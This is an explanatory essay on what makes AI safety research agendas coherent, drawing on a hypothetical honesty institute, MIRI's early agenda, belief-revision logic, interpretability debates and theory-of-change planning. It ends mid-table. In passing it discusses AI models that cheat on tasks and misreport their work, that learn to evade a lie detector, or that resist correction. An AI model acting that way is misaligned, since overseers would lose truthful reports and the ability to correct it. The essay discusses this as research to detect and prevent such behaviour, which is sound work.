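# AI safety research agendas: what makes a programme of work coherent

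## What an AI safety research agenda is

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. A research agenda in this field is a set of open questions together with the reasoning that connects and ranks them. Companies, universities, charities, governments and individual researchers publish agendas, which differ a good deal in how much of this reasoning they include.

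A few terms appear in nearly all agendas. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, and misalignment is the failure to do so. The philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences, in *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), traces misalignment to two causes, which often interact. Developers may train a system towards an objective that does not capture what they want. Or many behaviours may satisfy the objective during training, and the system may learn one that fails when conditions change. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained model. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a very large scale, such as mass deaths or a permanent loss of human control over powerful AI systems. Misalignment could cause such harm, and so could people who misuse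 a system that does what they ask.

### Five projects and the argument that joins them

Imagine an institute that runs five projects:

1. A lie detector, which reads a language model's internal activity and flags statements that the model itself represents as false.
2. A benchmark of 400 programming tasks in which a model has the chance to cheat and then misreport what it did.
3. A training method that penalises a model for false reports about its own work.
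4. A proof about spot checks: how many steps of a long piece of work a weaker supervisor must inspect before honest reporting becomes the model's best strategy.
5. A policy memo on what companies should have to show before they let AI systems do research with nobody watching.

The institute lists all five projects under "honesty" on its website, but they share only a topic and a funder. If the benchmark team resigned, the mathematician would carry on unaffected. If the director had to cut one project, she would have to decide by cost or by which team publishes most. This is a collection of projects, meaning research grouped by topic, team or funder, with no shared argument that makes one project depend on another.

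Now suppose the director writes down why she wants all five. She expects companies to hand much of their safety research to AI systems. Before that happens, she wants the companies to be able to tell whether those systems report their work honestly. The memo would make this a requirement. The benchmark provides the test, and the training method produces models that can pass it. But a model might pass only because it recognises the test, so the lie detector has to add evidence from inside the model. The proof covers work that is too long or too hard for people to grade in full, where the benchmark doesn't help.

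The projects are the same as before, but the argument already limits how people carry them out. For example, the training team must not reward the model for satisfying the lie detector, because the model could learn to evade the detector while still lying, and the institute would then lose its second source of evidence. Neither team would have had a reason to adopt that rule if it were working alone.

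The argument also rests on beliefs that may be false. Companies might not delegate the research, or might ignore the memo. A model that lies might carry no internal trace of the truth. The belief that it does carry one is a load-bearing assumption, meaning that the agenda would have to change if it were false. Nobody at the institute knows whether a detector built on small laboratory lies would catch a large one from a more capable model, so the director puts that question first. Her staff will try the detector on models that colleagues have trained to deceive before the memo team asks any government to rely on it. If the detector still fails after two redesigns, the memo team will drop the demand for internal evidence and the detector team will move to spot checks.

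### A working definition

With those additions the collection has become an agenda, and a coherent one. An agenda is coherent when its authors state six things:

1. A target outcome: what should be true in the world if the research succeeds.
2. A theory of change: the chain of steps by which a research result should lead to lower risk.
3. The assumptions behind that chain, about AI and about the people who would use the results.
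4. The main uncertainties, meaning the open questions that could alter the plan.
5. A rule for priorities, which settles what to study first and what to leave out.
6. What would make the agenda change.

This is a working definition, and the field has no agreed standard. The six parts come from the field's own templates and application forms. For example, MATS, a mentorship programme for people entering alignment research, uses a template called *Research Plan* (2024) that asks each participant for a threat model (an account of how AI could come to do great harm), a theory of change, key assumptions, uncertainties and likely failure modes. The marking scheme gives 40 of its 100 points to the theory of change, 40 to the planned work, and 20 to the threat model, where participants have to explain the importance, tractability and neglectedness of what they propose. AI Safety Camp, which assembles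 small teams around a project leader, asks for a backup plan and an account of what would have to be true of AGI and of human society for the theory of change to work.

The sixth part has the least support. *What makes a good AI safety plan*, from BlueDot Impact, an organisation that runs AI safety courses, asks what happens if key assumptions prove wrong and whether people could tell early that a plan was failing. In its call for proposals, Schmidt Sciences (2026) says a common fault in applications is not making clear what anyone would learn from a failure. Most of these forms, though, concern single projects that last months or a few years. A backup plan for a project covers less than a statement of what would lead a team to give up its whole approach, and the forms rarely require such a statement.

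Everyday usage is looser than the six-part definition. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual survey by the research group Arb Research, takes the agenda as its basic unit and groups work by similar methods, similar aims, or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators". Agendas in the survey vary greatly in coherence. It places Anthropic's Circuits work, an attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside models, at the coherent end and "iterative alignment", its name for the routine adjustment of models' behaviour during or after training, at the other. The survey estimates that more than 500 people work on iterative alignment full-time and describes it as leaderless. Under the six-part definition, iterative alignment would be a family of methods rather than an agenda.

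A portfolio, by contrast, is a set of agendas or projects that someone funds or runs together so that some succeed if others fail. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) is an example. The funder, since renamed Coefficient Giving, expected to spend about $40 million over five months across 21 research areas. It starred eight as favourites and warned applicants that three others would face a high bar. Its staff wanted techniques that would keep near-human-level AI agents safe. They suspected that many of these would break down as AI grew more capable, so they also wanted techniques that might work for superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. They said that the list leaned towards areas their grant evaluators knew, and that it would probably change. The areas share a purpose, but most could fail without causing the others to fail.

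### How the form spread

In December 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published one of the earliest AI safety documents to be called a research agenda. *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) argued that AI would one day surpass people and that almost any goal would give such a system reasons to acquire resources and resist correction. It therefore set out three challenges: building an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, specifying beneficial goals, and making sure the agent helps its programmers fix their inevitable mistakes. It used "aligned" to describe a smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues *beneficial* goals, which is more demanding than the usual meaning today. Schmidt Sciences in 2026, for example, asks only that behaviour match the intended specification.

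Soares and Fallenstein explained their theory of change by analogy with chess. No chess program searches the full tree of possible games, which is far too large, but Claude Shannon's 1950 description of that ideal search gave programmers the concepts they needed to judge practical shortcuts. For intelligent agents, Soares and Fallenstein likewise wanted theorists to describe the problem exactly first, so that engineers could later say why a real system should be trusted to solve it.

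They also explained how they decided what to leave out. A topic had to be one that people could not safely delegate to early smarter-than-human machines. Research on corrigibility, the willingness of a system to accept correction, met this criterion because a machine with reasons to deceive its operators is a poor choice to do that research. Computer vision did not, because an intelligent machine would have its own reasons to improve it. A topic also had to offer concrete problems that people could work on immediately, have few people working on it already, and help with aligned systems in particular. They excluded program verification, which they thought crucial, because an active community was already working on it. Six topics met all the criteria, four of them about the theory of reliable agents, such as how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent itself.

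The document does well on the first five parts of the working definition and poorly on the sixth. Soares and Fallenstein considered the possibility that the work would turn out to be irrelevant. They replied that anyone who works in advance runs this risk, and that starting early was still wiser than leaving the theory to the last minute, but they named no finding in that reply that would lead them to stop. MIRI nevertheless broadened its direction. In a July 2016 update to *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), it retitled the document "Agent Foundations" to distinguish it from a second agenda, on advanced machine learning, that it planned to pursue in parallel.

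*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared the same year. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes it as turning philosophical worries into a technical agenda of five problems. Laboratory and academic agendas multiplied from about 2018. The *Research Agendas* index page on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for technical researchers, lists more than a hundred posts. They include one on training agents through learned models of human preferences, another on a mathematical theory of learning agents, and commentaries in which researchers analyse one another's plans.

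Published research also grew. Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found 6,442 on AI safety or AI ethics, of which 2,874 matched only their safety keywords. They excluded preprints, so the count misses much of the writing in which people set out agendas. They also found that 83 per cent of collaborations were either among safety researchers or among ethics researchers. Ethics researchers, who concentrate on present harms such as biased systems, mostly work apart from the people who post agendas on the Alignment Forum.

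By 2026 the form had spread well beyond research groups. In May 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, published *Our Research Agenda*, which covers criminal misuse and cyberattacks as well as systems that escape human control. It prioritises risks that could do severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, risks that the most advanced AI makes worse, and solutions that a government body is best placed to deliver. Anthropic (2026) issued an agenda for its new Anthropic Institute in May 2026, with questions about economic change, threats and resilience, AI systems in everyday use, and AI that does AI research. Governance researchers write agendas too. *AI governance to avoid extinction* starts from the view that a halt to frontier AI development is the most credible way for humanity to survive, so most of its questions are about how to set up and enforce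 one.

### Why teams describe themselves by their agendas

The value of a finished AI safety result is seldom clear from the result alone. Much of the research is about systems that did not exist when the work began, so a reader cannot check whether it made them safer. A theorem about spot checks, for example, has no obvious bearing on safety until someone explains which future failure it should prevent. The Alignment Forum's editors say the purpose of agendas is to make research "more legible" and encourage discussion of priorities.

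Coordination is another reason, and the Alignment Team at UK AISI makes the fullest case for it. Strong evidence that a human-level system is aligned would require a theoretical argument for the method, experiments that test the theory, and engineering that makes the method efficient enough to use. Each part affects the others. For example, a theoretical protocol is of little use if nobody can implement it efficiently. Which project is most useful therefore depends on what other people are doing. The team argues that when nobody maps these connections, researchers drift towards problems that are elegant or easy to test and leave gaps elsewhere.

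A research agenda also helps with recruitment. UK AISI's Alignment Team wants to divide the larger problem into well-defined pieces and pay specialists from outside the field to solve them. It hopes to hear from complexity theorists, game theorists and cognitive scientists, among others. A complexity theorist can work on one piece without first accepting the whole case about AI risk. The agenda for UK AISI as a whole includes hiring priorities. When Anthropic launched its institute in March 2026, it advertised for staff to "pull various parts of our research agenda together".

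Research agendas have been tied to funding almost from the start. An early survey of research topics on Open Philanthropy's website was addressed to potential grantees and included thanks to MIRI for its technical agenda. Schmidt Sciences, which offers grants of up to $5 million or more, lists "Research Agenda Fit" first among its selection criteria. Thinking Machines, an AI company, requires a one-page summary "explaining the research agenda" for its *Safety Research Grants*. Governments use research agendas to attract funding to the whole field, which is a stated aim of Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026).

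This history has shaped the form. MATS modelled its template on an ideal grant application, and tells participants that they need to explain their work "persuasively and tactfully" to funders. An applicant can learn to fill in every heading for a project chosen for other reasons, such as the team's skills or available equipment. One way to check for this is to remove an assumption and ask whether the list of projects, or their order, would change. The imaginary institute's plan would change, because without the belief that lying leaves an internal trace, the director would have no reason to test the detector first. If a team's plan stays the same whichever assumption is removed, the team probably chose the projects first and wrote the argument afterwards.

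## How shared beliefs produce an agenda's questions

Philosophy has a formal version of the informal test of removing an assumption to see what else changes. Olsson and Westlund (2006), in *On the Role of the Research Agenda in Epistemic Change*, worked out how a person's open questions depend on what that person believes. They were criticising the standard theory of belief revision, the branch of logic that studies how people should change their minds, and were not writing about AI. That theory represents a person by a set of beliefs and an ordering of how firmly she holds each one.

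Olsson and Westlund thought this left something out. Suppose two people believe that a lottery is fair, then learn that the organiser's wife has won the top prize. The news does not contradict the belief, but both stop taking it for granted. The first starts to wonder whether someone rigged the draw. The second cares just as much about fair lotteries, but drops the belief and gives the matter no further thought. The two now believe the same things equally firmly, but only the first has an open question, which is the sensible reaction.

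### Beliefs, firmness and questions

Olsson and Westlund represent an inquirer as a triple, ⟨K, E, A⟩. K is everything she believes, including whatever follows logically from it. E ranks those beliefs by how firmly she holds them, and she uses it to decide which to give up. If she must stop believing "a and b", logic requires her to drop at least one of the two, and she drops the one she holds less firmly. A is her research agenda, the set of questions she wants answered.

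They identify a question with the set of its possible answers, Q = {a₁, …, aₙ}. Not every set of sentences qualifies. Q is a question for someone with beliefs K only if it meets two conditions:

1. K implies that exactly one of the answers is true.
2. K does not narrow the truth down any further, to a smaller group of the answers.

A question's presuppositions are what a researcher must already believe for the question to make sense. She has to know enough to be sure that one of the answers she is considering is right, but not enough to rule any of them out.

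### An example from interpretability

Much of a language model's computation happens in multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are blocks of simple units called neurons. Each neuron computes a number, called its activation, and adds a fixed vector, scaled by that number, to the residual stream, a running store of information that all the layers share.

If each neuron stood for one concept, researchers could read a network neuron by neuron, but for years most thought this hopeless. One well-known neuron fired when an image showed a cat's face, but also when it showed the front of a car. Almost no neuron made sense in the last layer of InceptionV1, an image model that early researchers studied closely. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it seems to have several unrelated functions. The usual explanation, called superposition, was that a network has more concepts to represent than neurons,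 so it stores each concept as a pattern across many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many patterns. Researchers at Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding". The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) still gives polysemantic neurons as the reason to look for other units.

Anyone who accepts this needs a way to separate the concepts. One tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express the first network's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. Another is the transcoder, which learns a similar list while reproducing what a whole MLP block does to its input.

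An imaginary researcher believes that the network mixes its concepts across neurons. She also believes that one kind of method separates them best, either the sparse autoencoder, the transcoder or some other method. Her K supports the question "Which method separates the concepts best?", with the answers Q = {autoencoder, transcoder, other}. Each label is short for a full sentence, such as "the network mixes its concepts, and sparse autoencoders separate them best".

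She runs a comparison and concludes that sparse autoencoders are not the best. (Google DeepMind's interpretability team made roughly this judgement in 2025, when it gave them lower priority.) Olsson and Westlund update her agenda by truncation, which means that when she gains a new belief, she deletes every answer incompatible with it. Her question becomes {transcoder, other}. They first tried the more obvious rule of removing a question when it is answered. But she has only learned that one candidate is wrong, so that rule would leave the question unchanged, with an answer she no longer thinks possible still on the list, which breaks the second condition.

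If a later experiment favours transcoders, truncation leaves {transcoder}. A question with one remaining answer is settled but stays on the agenda as a record. That record lets Olsson and Westlund distinguish a belief someone adopted because it answered a question from one she happened to pick up.

Contraction is the opposite change, in which someone gives up a belief. Olsson and Westlund think that when someone's beliefs are consistent, a good reason to give one up is to consider an alternative fairly. Contraction therefore opens a question whose possible answers include both the old belief and the alternative. If the researcher begins to doubt that the network mixes its concepts at all, the new question is "Do neurons mix unrelated concepts, or does each have one main job?"

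She also has to take her old question off the agenda, although nobody has answered it. Every answer to it included the claim that the network mixes its concepts, and once K no longer contains that claim, K cannot imply that one of the answers is true. Olsson and Westlund give the example of someone who gives up the belief that god exists, for whom whether god is evil or benevolent is no longer a question. They add that many questions may rest on one belief, so a single contraction can have effects throughout an agenda.

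Beyond this they gave only conditions that contraction should meet, not a full procedure for it. Enqvist (2010) took up the rest of the problem in *Contraction in Interrogative Belief Revision*, and wanted an inquirer's long-term interests to survive a change of belief. The imaginary researcher needs something like that, since she still wants to know how to read networks. She cannot keep her old question by rewording it. She could read "autoencoder" as "neither of the other two is best", which meant the same thing before her doubts. But if the network does not mix its concepts, no method separates them, and all three reworded answers are true at once.

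Enqvist's solution uses a fixed topic, which is a set of statements. The inquirer rebuilds her question from every combination of true and false that her current beliefs allow. The statements "autoencoders separate the concepts" and "transcoders separate the concepts" give four combinations: only the first is true, only the second, both or neither. If she is sure that exactly one is true, she can ignore "both" and "neither". When she stops being sure, "neither" returns to the list and she still has a question to work on.

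### What happened to the question in 2026

In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most of the field, including himself, had misread the evidence for superposition. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and had helped to find the circuit that first introduced the idea, in which a car detector seemed to scatter its signal over unrelated dog neurons. He argues that nothing later in the network recovers the scattered signal, and as far as he knows, nobody has published a second candidate circuit. He also retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping the size and training data the same, and found that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

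For language models, he relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. Taking each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, he estimates that about 90 per cent have one main job and another 7 per cent have two related jobs. Only 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. An OpenAI project that he started in 2023 interpreted about 1.7 per cent of neurons by its most generous measure. He warns that the new figure depends on how one treats weak activations and what one counts as a single job.

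A month later, Shone and Dunlap (2026) published *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, based on work done in Anthropic's fellowship programme. They asked what a neuron contributes to the output when it fires, whereas earlier researchers had mostly asked what makes it fire. They tested their ideas by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" when the text concerns either the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

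The "John" neuron exposes a problem with the question that the researcher has just opened. It fires on unrelated kinds of text, which suggests mixing, but it always adds the same thing, which suggests one main job. Both answers can be true at once, so the question fails the first condition and she has to split it into three: whether a neuron fires on unrelated inputs, whether it writes unrelated concepts at once, and whether a fact depends on many neurons. The old belief about mixing combined all three. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, had already separated the observation, polysemanticity, from its explanation, superposition. It describes three ways in which neurons could be polysemantic without any superposition.

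The biggest question to reopen is which unit to study. Some of the evidence predates Cammarata's essay. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do, and used the neurons to trace circuits directly. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examined 13 transcoders and found that nearly half of the features active in late layers were copies of single neurons.

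Cammarata thinks that people can study the network as it is. If he is right, the imaginary researcher no longer needs to ask which method must separate the concepts before anyone can study the neurons. Some learned features may still be useful. In the transcoder comparison, the features that were not copies of neurons varied between training runs and did not match the block's own computation, but they represented many additional concepts that people could interpret. It is still worth asking what those features are, which researchers can do without assuming that neurons are unreadable.

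Questions about how neurons work together also remain, because facts still depend on many neurons, and so do most practical questions about detection. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used individual neurons to detect harmful text. They did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Someone who wants the most accurate detector would therefore still train a classifier, whatever they believe about polysemantic neurons.

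### How far the findings reach

All this concerns MLP neurons, which there is reason to expect to be special, because the network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron's value separately. This makes the individual neuron a meaningful axis by construction. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) points out that the network applies no such function to the coordinates of the residual stream, although similar patterns recur along those coordinates in independently trained models. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects concepts to share space in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not in the neurons. For researchers who work on the residual stream, how to separate concepts may be as good a question as it was in 2023.

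The measurements also come from a small number of models. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, studied only Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. When they switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in its specialised "expert" blocks, its prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. A judge model given short written descriptions of neurons could predict with 95 per cent accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage, when the comparison passages were random text. But the researchers accept that some neurons are polysemantic. A reply by inneratom-ai (2026), *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9 per cent limit on added error to 23 open models. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed for each token (a word or part of a word) fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, but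 the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if each neuron is readable, there are far more to read in a large model. The reply does not test the 90 per cent figure, but its author plans to do so next.

For safety, the choice of text may matter more than the choice of model. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks whether the Goodfire results would hold on gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that a model has to learn on the spot. People most need to know what a model is doing in these conditions, and a neuron that has one function on ordinary web pages might have a different one there.

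Cammarata explains most of the neurons that still look messy by what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron's function branches during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Olsson and Westlund discuss this sort of explanation, which protects a theory from awkward observations, as when an astronomer adds one more epicycle. They think such a move is legitimate if the person who makes it also commits to looking for independent evidence. Cammarata has started to do this by following neurons through training. But an explanation that can connect "iy" to "do it yourself" could probably connect many other things, so somebody needs to say in advance which combinations it would not cover.

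On this evidence, the researcher should stop assuming that MLP neurons mix concepts, but she should not yet believe the opposite, since Cammarata himself calls his view a working hypothesis.

### A test of coherence

The formal model suggests two checks for any list of projects. The first is whether their questions share presuppositions, so that giving up one belief would invalidate or change several of them. The second is whether answering one question would rule out possible answers to the others.

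The imaginary institute with five projects on honesty passes. Its lie-detector team asks which method best finds the internal trace of a lie, and its policy team asks what internal evidence companies should have to show. Both questions presuppose that there is a trace. The proof about spot checks does not, but it is connected in the other way. If the mathematician shows that inspecting one step in twenty is enough to make honesty a model's best strategy, the policy team can rule out requiring people to review everything. The neuron findings may matter a great deal to interpretability, but they would hardly affect this agenda, even though it uses interpretability. A detector that learns from labelled true and false statements needs a trace to find, and it makes little difference whether that trace sits in one neuron or in thousands.

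The first check is too easy to pass if any shared belief counts, since every project on language models presupposes that language models exist. The check is informative only for beliefs that a well-informed colleague might reject, and the team itself tends not to hold those very firmly. A funder building a portfolio may want its projects to fail both checks, so that they don't all rest on one belief.

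The model covers only questions with a finite list of answers that the inquirer already has in mind. Olsson and Westlund concede in a footnote that people often ask questions with no particular idea of how the answer might look, and much of alignment involves such questions. The "other" in the researcher's list hides the problem, because nobody can design an experiment to test a method that nobody has thought of. The model also doesn't rank questions by urgency. Olsson and Westlund wanted it to, since a contradiction in one's beliefs is more urgent than an ordinary open question, and they suggested that the firmness of a belief might depend on the importance of the questions it answers. They didn't develop the idea, and ranking questions by the value of an answer needs other tools.

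Enqvist also points out that people are not usually certain of their theories. If a research director's confidence in superposition falls from 90 per cent to 50 per cent, the change does not void any question, but she will probably move a few people from one project to another. The formal model cannot describe that shift in staffing.

### Two ways to order a field's questions

Olsson and Westlund describe a single inquirer. Two alignment researchers, Cameron Berg and Adam Shimi, have each tried to set out how the questions of a whole field depend on one another. Berg puts five questions in order:

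1. What learning architecture will AGI use?
2. What are the most likely bad outcomes of that architecture?
3. What proposals for control would make those outcomes less likely?
4. How could people get those proposals implemented?
5. When will AGI arrive?

Of the five questions, the second, third and fourth each presuppose an answer to the one before. Berg claims that AGI safety research cannot succeed without answering all five, but he does not think people must finish one before starting the next, and wants work on all of them to begin as soon as possible. He also suggests that researchers list their own answers at the top of each technical paper, with a note on how their views have changed. These answers would be part of what Olsson and Westlund call K, and listing them would let a reader who disagreed with the paper see at once whether they disputed the result or the beliefs behind it.

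Shimi's scheme has three parts: a view of what AI systems will be like, a view of what it means for them to behave well, and a view of how to bring that about. The third depends on the first two, which are independent of each other. Shimi thinks that large alignment proposals usually bundle all three, and that separating them shows where two proposals really disagree. For example, two researchers may expect the same kind of AI but want different things from it. He thinks it is too early to settle either of the first two parts, and would rather people developed and compared several versions of each. One reader objected that the scheme was too abstract to help anyone decide what to do differently, and that researchers were already fairly good at not committing to a single picture. Shimi granted that the scheme is a tool for philosophy of science, but replied that researchers do a little philosophy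 of science whenever they choose what to work on.

The more serious criticism is that a fixed order blocks revision. A reader of Berg's scheme argued that researchers should use what they learn at each step to correct the structure, even if that means going back. The reader also thought that the question about timing could move up to second place, and that words such as "control" and "bad outcomes" already favoured some answers. Berg largely agreed, and said he meant the scheme as a draft. Later answers can change earlier questions. If every proposal for controlling some architecture failed, the first question would change from which architecture companies will use to which one they should be allowed to use.

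The neuron dispute supports the critic. The question of which unit to study comes before the question of which method to use, and much of the field treated the first as settled for years while it compared methods. Part of the evidence that reopened it came from work on methods, when researchers looked inside their transcoders and found neurons. They would not have had that evidence if they had refused to build transcoders until everyone agreed on the unit.

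## The path from a research result to lower risk

A better method for interpreting neural networks reduces risk only if someone uses it in time on a system that would otherwise have done harm. An agenda's theory of change describes how its proponents expect that to happen and why they believe each step will work.

### Origins in the evaluation of social programmes

The idea became popular among evaluators of anti-poverty programmes in the United States. From the early 1960s, charities and the federal government paid for projects that tried to improve many parts of life in a poor neighbourhood at once. A project might replace several centralised services with local family centres and help the parents of young children get to know one another. If the children were doing better five years later, an evaluator could not easily tell which part had helped, or whether the project had helped at all.

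In her 1995 article *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory*, the sociologist Carol Weiss argued that an evaluator should begin with the theory behind the programme. Once the organisers have written down how they expect each step to lead to the next, the evaluator can check the steps one at a time. For example, a programme to improve children's health through family centres might fail because the law stopped agencies from pooling their budgets and the centres never opened, or because they opened and families stayed away. Comparing children's health before and after the programme would not show which had happened.

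Weiss wrote the article for the Aspen Institute, an American policy organisation. The institute's roundtable of community leaders has worked on problems of evaluation since that year, according to its *Community Change* (2006). Sharon Rallis, a former president of the American Evaluation Association and a student of Weiss, says the article became a classic. Weiss returned to the subject in 1997. In 2007, Patricia Rogers's *Theory-Based Evaluation* found that evaluators everywhere were using programme theory, but often simplistically.

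Most versions of the chain have the same parts. Inputs are money, people and data. Researchers turn them into outputs, such as papers, datasets and tools. An outcome is something other people do differently because of the outputs, and the impact is the lasting change that follows. ISPC's *Strategic overview of CGIAR Research programs* (2012) points out that a logic model lists these parts in order without explaining why one should lead to the next. (CGIAR is a global network of agricultural research centres, and the ISPC was its council of scientific advisers.) A theory of change adds the explanation by stating the assumption behind each step.

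For the imaginary institute's lie detector, the output is a working tool, and the use is a company running it on the AI systems that do its safety research. The outcome is that managers withdraw a system that misreports its work, and the impact is a lower chance that a dishonest system corrupts the safety research on its successors. The step from output to use assumes that companies want the tool and can afford to run it. The step from use to outcome assumes that managers will act on an alarm even when the system is profitable.

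### Building the chain backwards

Researchers usually know more about their next experiment than about the person who will use the result. Many guides therefore recommend backward planning, which means starting from the desired outcome and repeatedly asking what must be true just before it. In *ToC Design Guidance*, Belcher, Bonaiuti and Child (2021) advised CGIAR's research teams to define the impact first, then work out who would have to do what to bring it about, then what would have to happen before that, and only then choose the research. Teams also write down their assumptions, look for gaps and repeat the process. The logic of the chain must follow the rule "no miracles allowed". Teams are asked to describe every outcome as an action by a particular actor, and to avoid the word "and", which usually hides a second outcome.

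Suppose the imaginary institute wants no company to rely on safety research from a dishonest AI system. The last step towards that goal is for a manager to withdraw a system after seeing evidence that it misreports its work. The manager needs evidence worth acting on, the authority to act and a reason to accept the delay. The lie detector provides only the evidence. The policy memo might provide the reason, if it leads to a rule. None of the five projects deals with the manager's authority, and a team that planned forwards from its detector could easily have missed that gap.

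Teams find the outcome the hardest step to describe, according to the Agile Initiative's *Our approach to Theory of change in research* (2026), a guide from a rapid environmental research programme at the University of Oxford. The guide suggests that teams also write "theories of no change" and theories of negative change. The lie detector would have no effect if companies tested it once and then left it off. It would do harm if a company cut back on human review after installing it and the detector then missed important lies.

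Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) warn in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* that backward planning can mislead, because working back from a failure to one root cause leaves out much of what makes accidents likely. Accidents in complex systems often have several causes that strengthen one another, such as pressure from competitors, a poor safety culture, and alarms so frequent that operators ignore them. Making a safety feature cheaper may do a great deal of good without blocking any particular failure. They therefore think it is a mistake to require every project to have a direct link to a failure.

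According to the ISPC, a plan that is too simple misses important interactions, and one that is too complex paralyses the people who have to carry it out. An agenda can address both problems fairly well by including several chains, some of them indirect, as long as each identifies someone who will do something differently. For example, "reduces the feature's overhead enough for product teams to leave it on" identifies such people, whereas "improves safety culture" does not.

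### Who uses the result

Research lowers risk most directly when developers adopt a technique it produces. A technique can work and still not be widely adopted, as adversarial training shows. Researchers train a network on inputs altered to fool it, which makes it much harder to fool. But the network also becomes less accurate on ordinary inputs and takes considerably more computation to train. Hendrycks and Mazeika noted in 2022 that most image classifiers in real use were not trained this way for these reasons.

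They recommend research that makes safety features cheaper and want researchers to start early, citing an estimate that people make about 75 per cent of safety-critical decisions early in a system's development. The estimate comes from a 1984 report on buying aircraft, and AI developers replace their models far more often than air forces replace their planes. Developers therefore get more chances to add a feature late, so the case for starting early is probably weaker for methods that can be added to a finished model than for methods that change training.

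A result can also change a decision without anyone adopting a technique. In 2025, for example, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave sparse autoencoders lower priority because of evidence about the method. Decisions by companies and governments affect the risk more directly. The evidence has to arrive before the decision and be able to change it. If a company would have withdrawn a model anyway, a report on its faults did not lower the risk.

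Another route is a warning, which gives people time to prepare for something they had not considered. *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2020) gives the example of H. G. Wells, who imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and sketched their political consequences, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard to foresee a dangerous arms race. But the failed attempt to bring nuclear weapons under international control in 1945 and 1946 depended on much that Wells could not have known, including espionage, American public opinion and the personalities of a few officials. Even an accurate warning requires people with the knowledge and access to act on it decades later, and training those people is a fourth route.

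### Written answers and trained people

Dafoe, who led the Centre for the Governance of AI before moving to Google DeepMind, describes the impact of research in two stages. Research first produces assets, and later someone such as an AI researcher, chief executive, general or head of state uses them to make an important decision. The assets include technical solutions and strategic insights, but also a shared view of the risks, competent advisers, and the authority and contacts that get those advisers a hearing.

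Dafoe contrasts two views of where the value of research lies. On the product model, it lies mainly in written answers to specific questions. This model suits vaccine research, where everyone knows in advance what the product is for. On the field-building model, most of the value lies in the expertise researchers gain, the junior researchers they train and the credibility they earn. Dafoe estimates that roughly 80 per cent of the value of AI governance research comes from assets other than the written product.

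He has no measurements to support the figure and instead argues that nobody can foresee the important decisions in enough detail to make them now. He predicts that any plan for the international control of AI written many years ahead will almost certainly fail, but he thinks the people who tried to write one will be much better prepared when the time comes.

How far this applies depends on how predictable the decision is. A company that must decide next year whether to let a model do research unsupervised needs specific evidence for its safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. The lie detector is a product for that company. A treaty negotiation at an unknown date, between governments not yet elected, is much more like the nuclear case.

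Field-building can also justify almost any project, because every project trains somebody. If four-fifths of the value lies in the people, the choice of question seems to matter much less than an agenda implies. Dafoe's partial answer is that the best way to build a field may still be to reward good research, much as governments fund basic science on its merits and gain trained scientists as a by-product. An agenda that relies on field-building should still explain which people it will train, for which decisions, and why this project would prepare them better than another. Access to decision-makers also matters. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that he moved to Google DeepMind because people inside a company understand its decisions better and can advise more of those who make them.

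### Multiplying the links

A chain of plausible links can be unlikely as a whole. Suppose a company will one day give safety research to a model that lies about its work, and the institute wants to know how likely its detector is to prevent the harm. The chances in this table are invented. Each is the chance that a link holds if all the earlier links have held.

| Link | What has to be true | Chance | Total if this link alone becomes 0.8 |
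|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The detector catches lies in models that colleagues trained to deceive | 0.5 | 0.134 |
| 2 | It also works on a more capable model doing real research | 0.6 | 0.112 |
| 3 | The company runs it on that model | 0.7 | 0.096 |
| 4 | Managers stop the model when the detector flags a lie | 0.5 | 0.134 |
| 5 | Stopping the model prevents harm that nothing else would have prevented | 0.8 | 0.084 |

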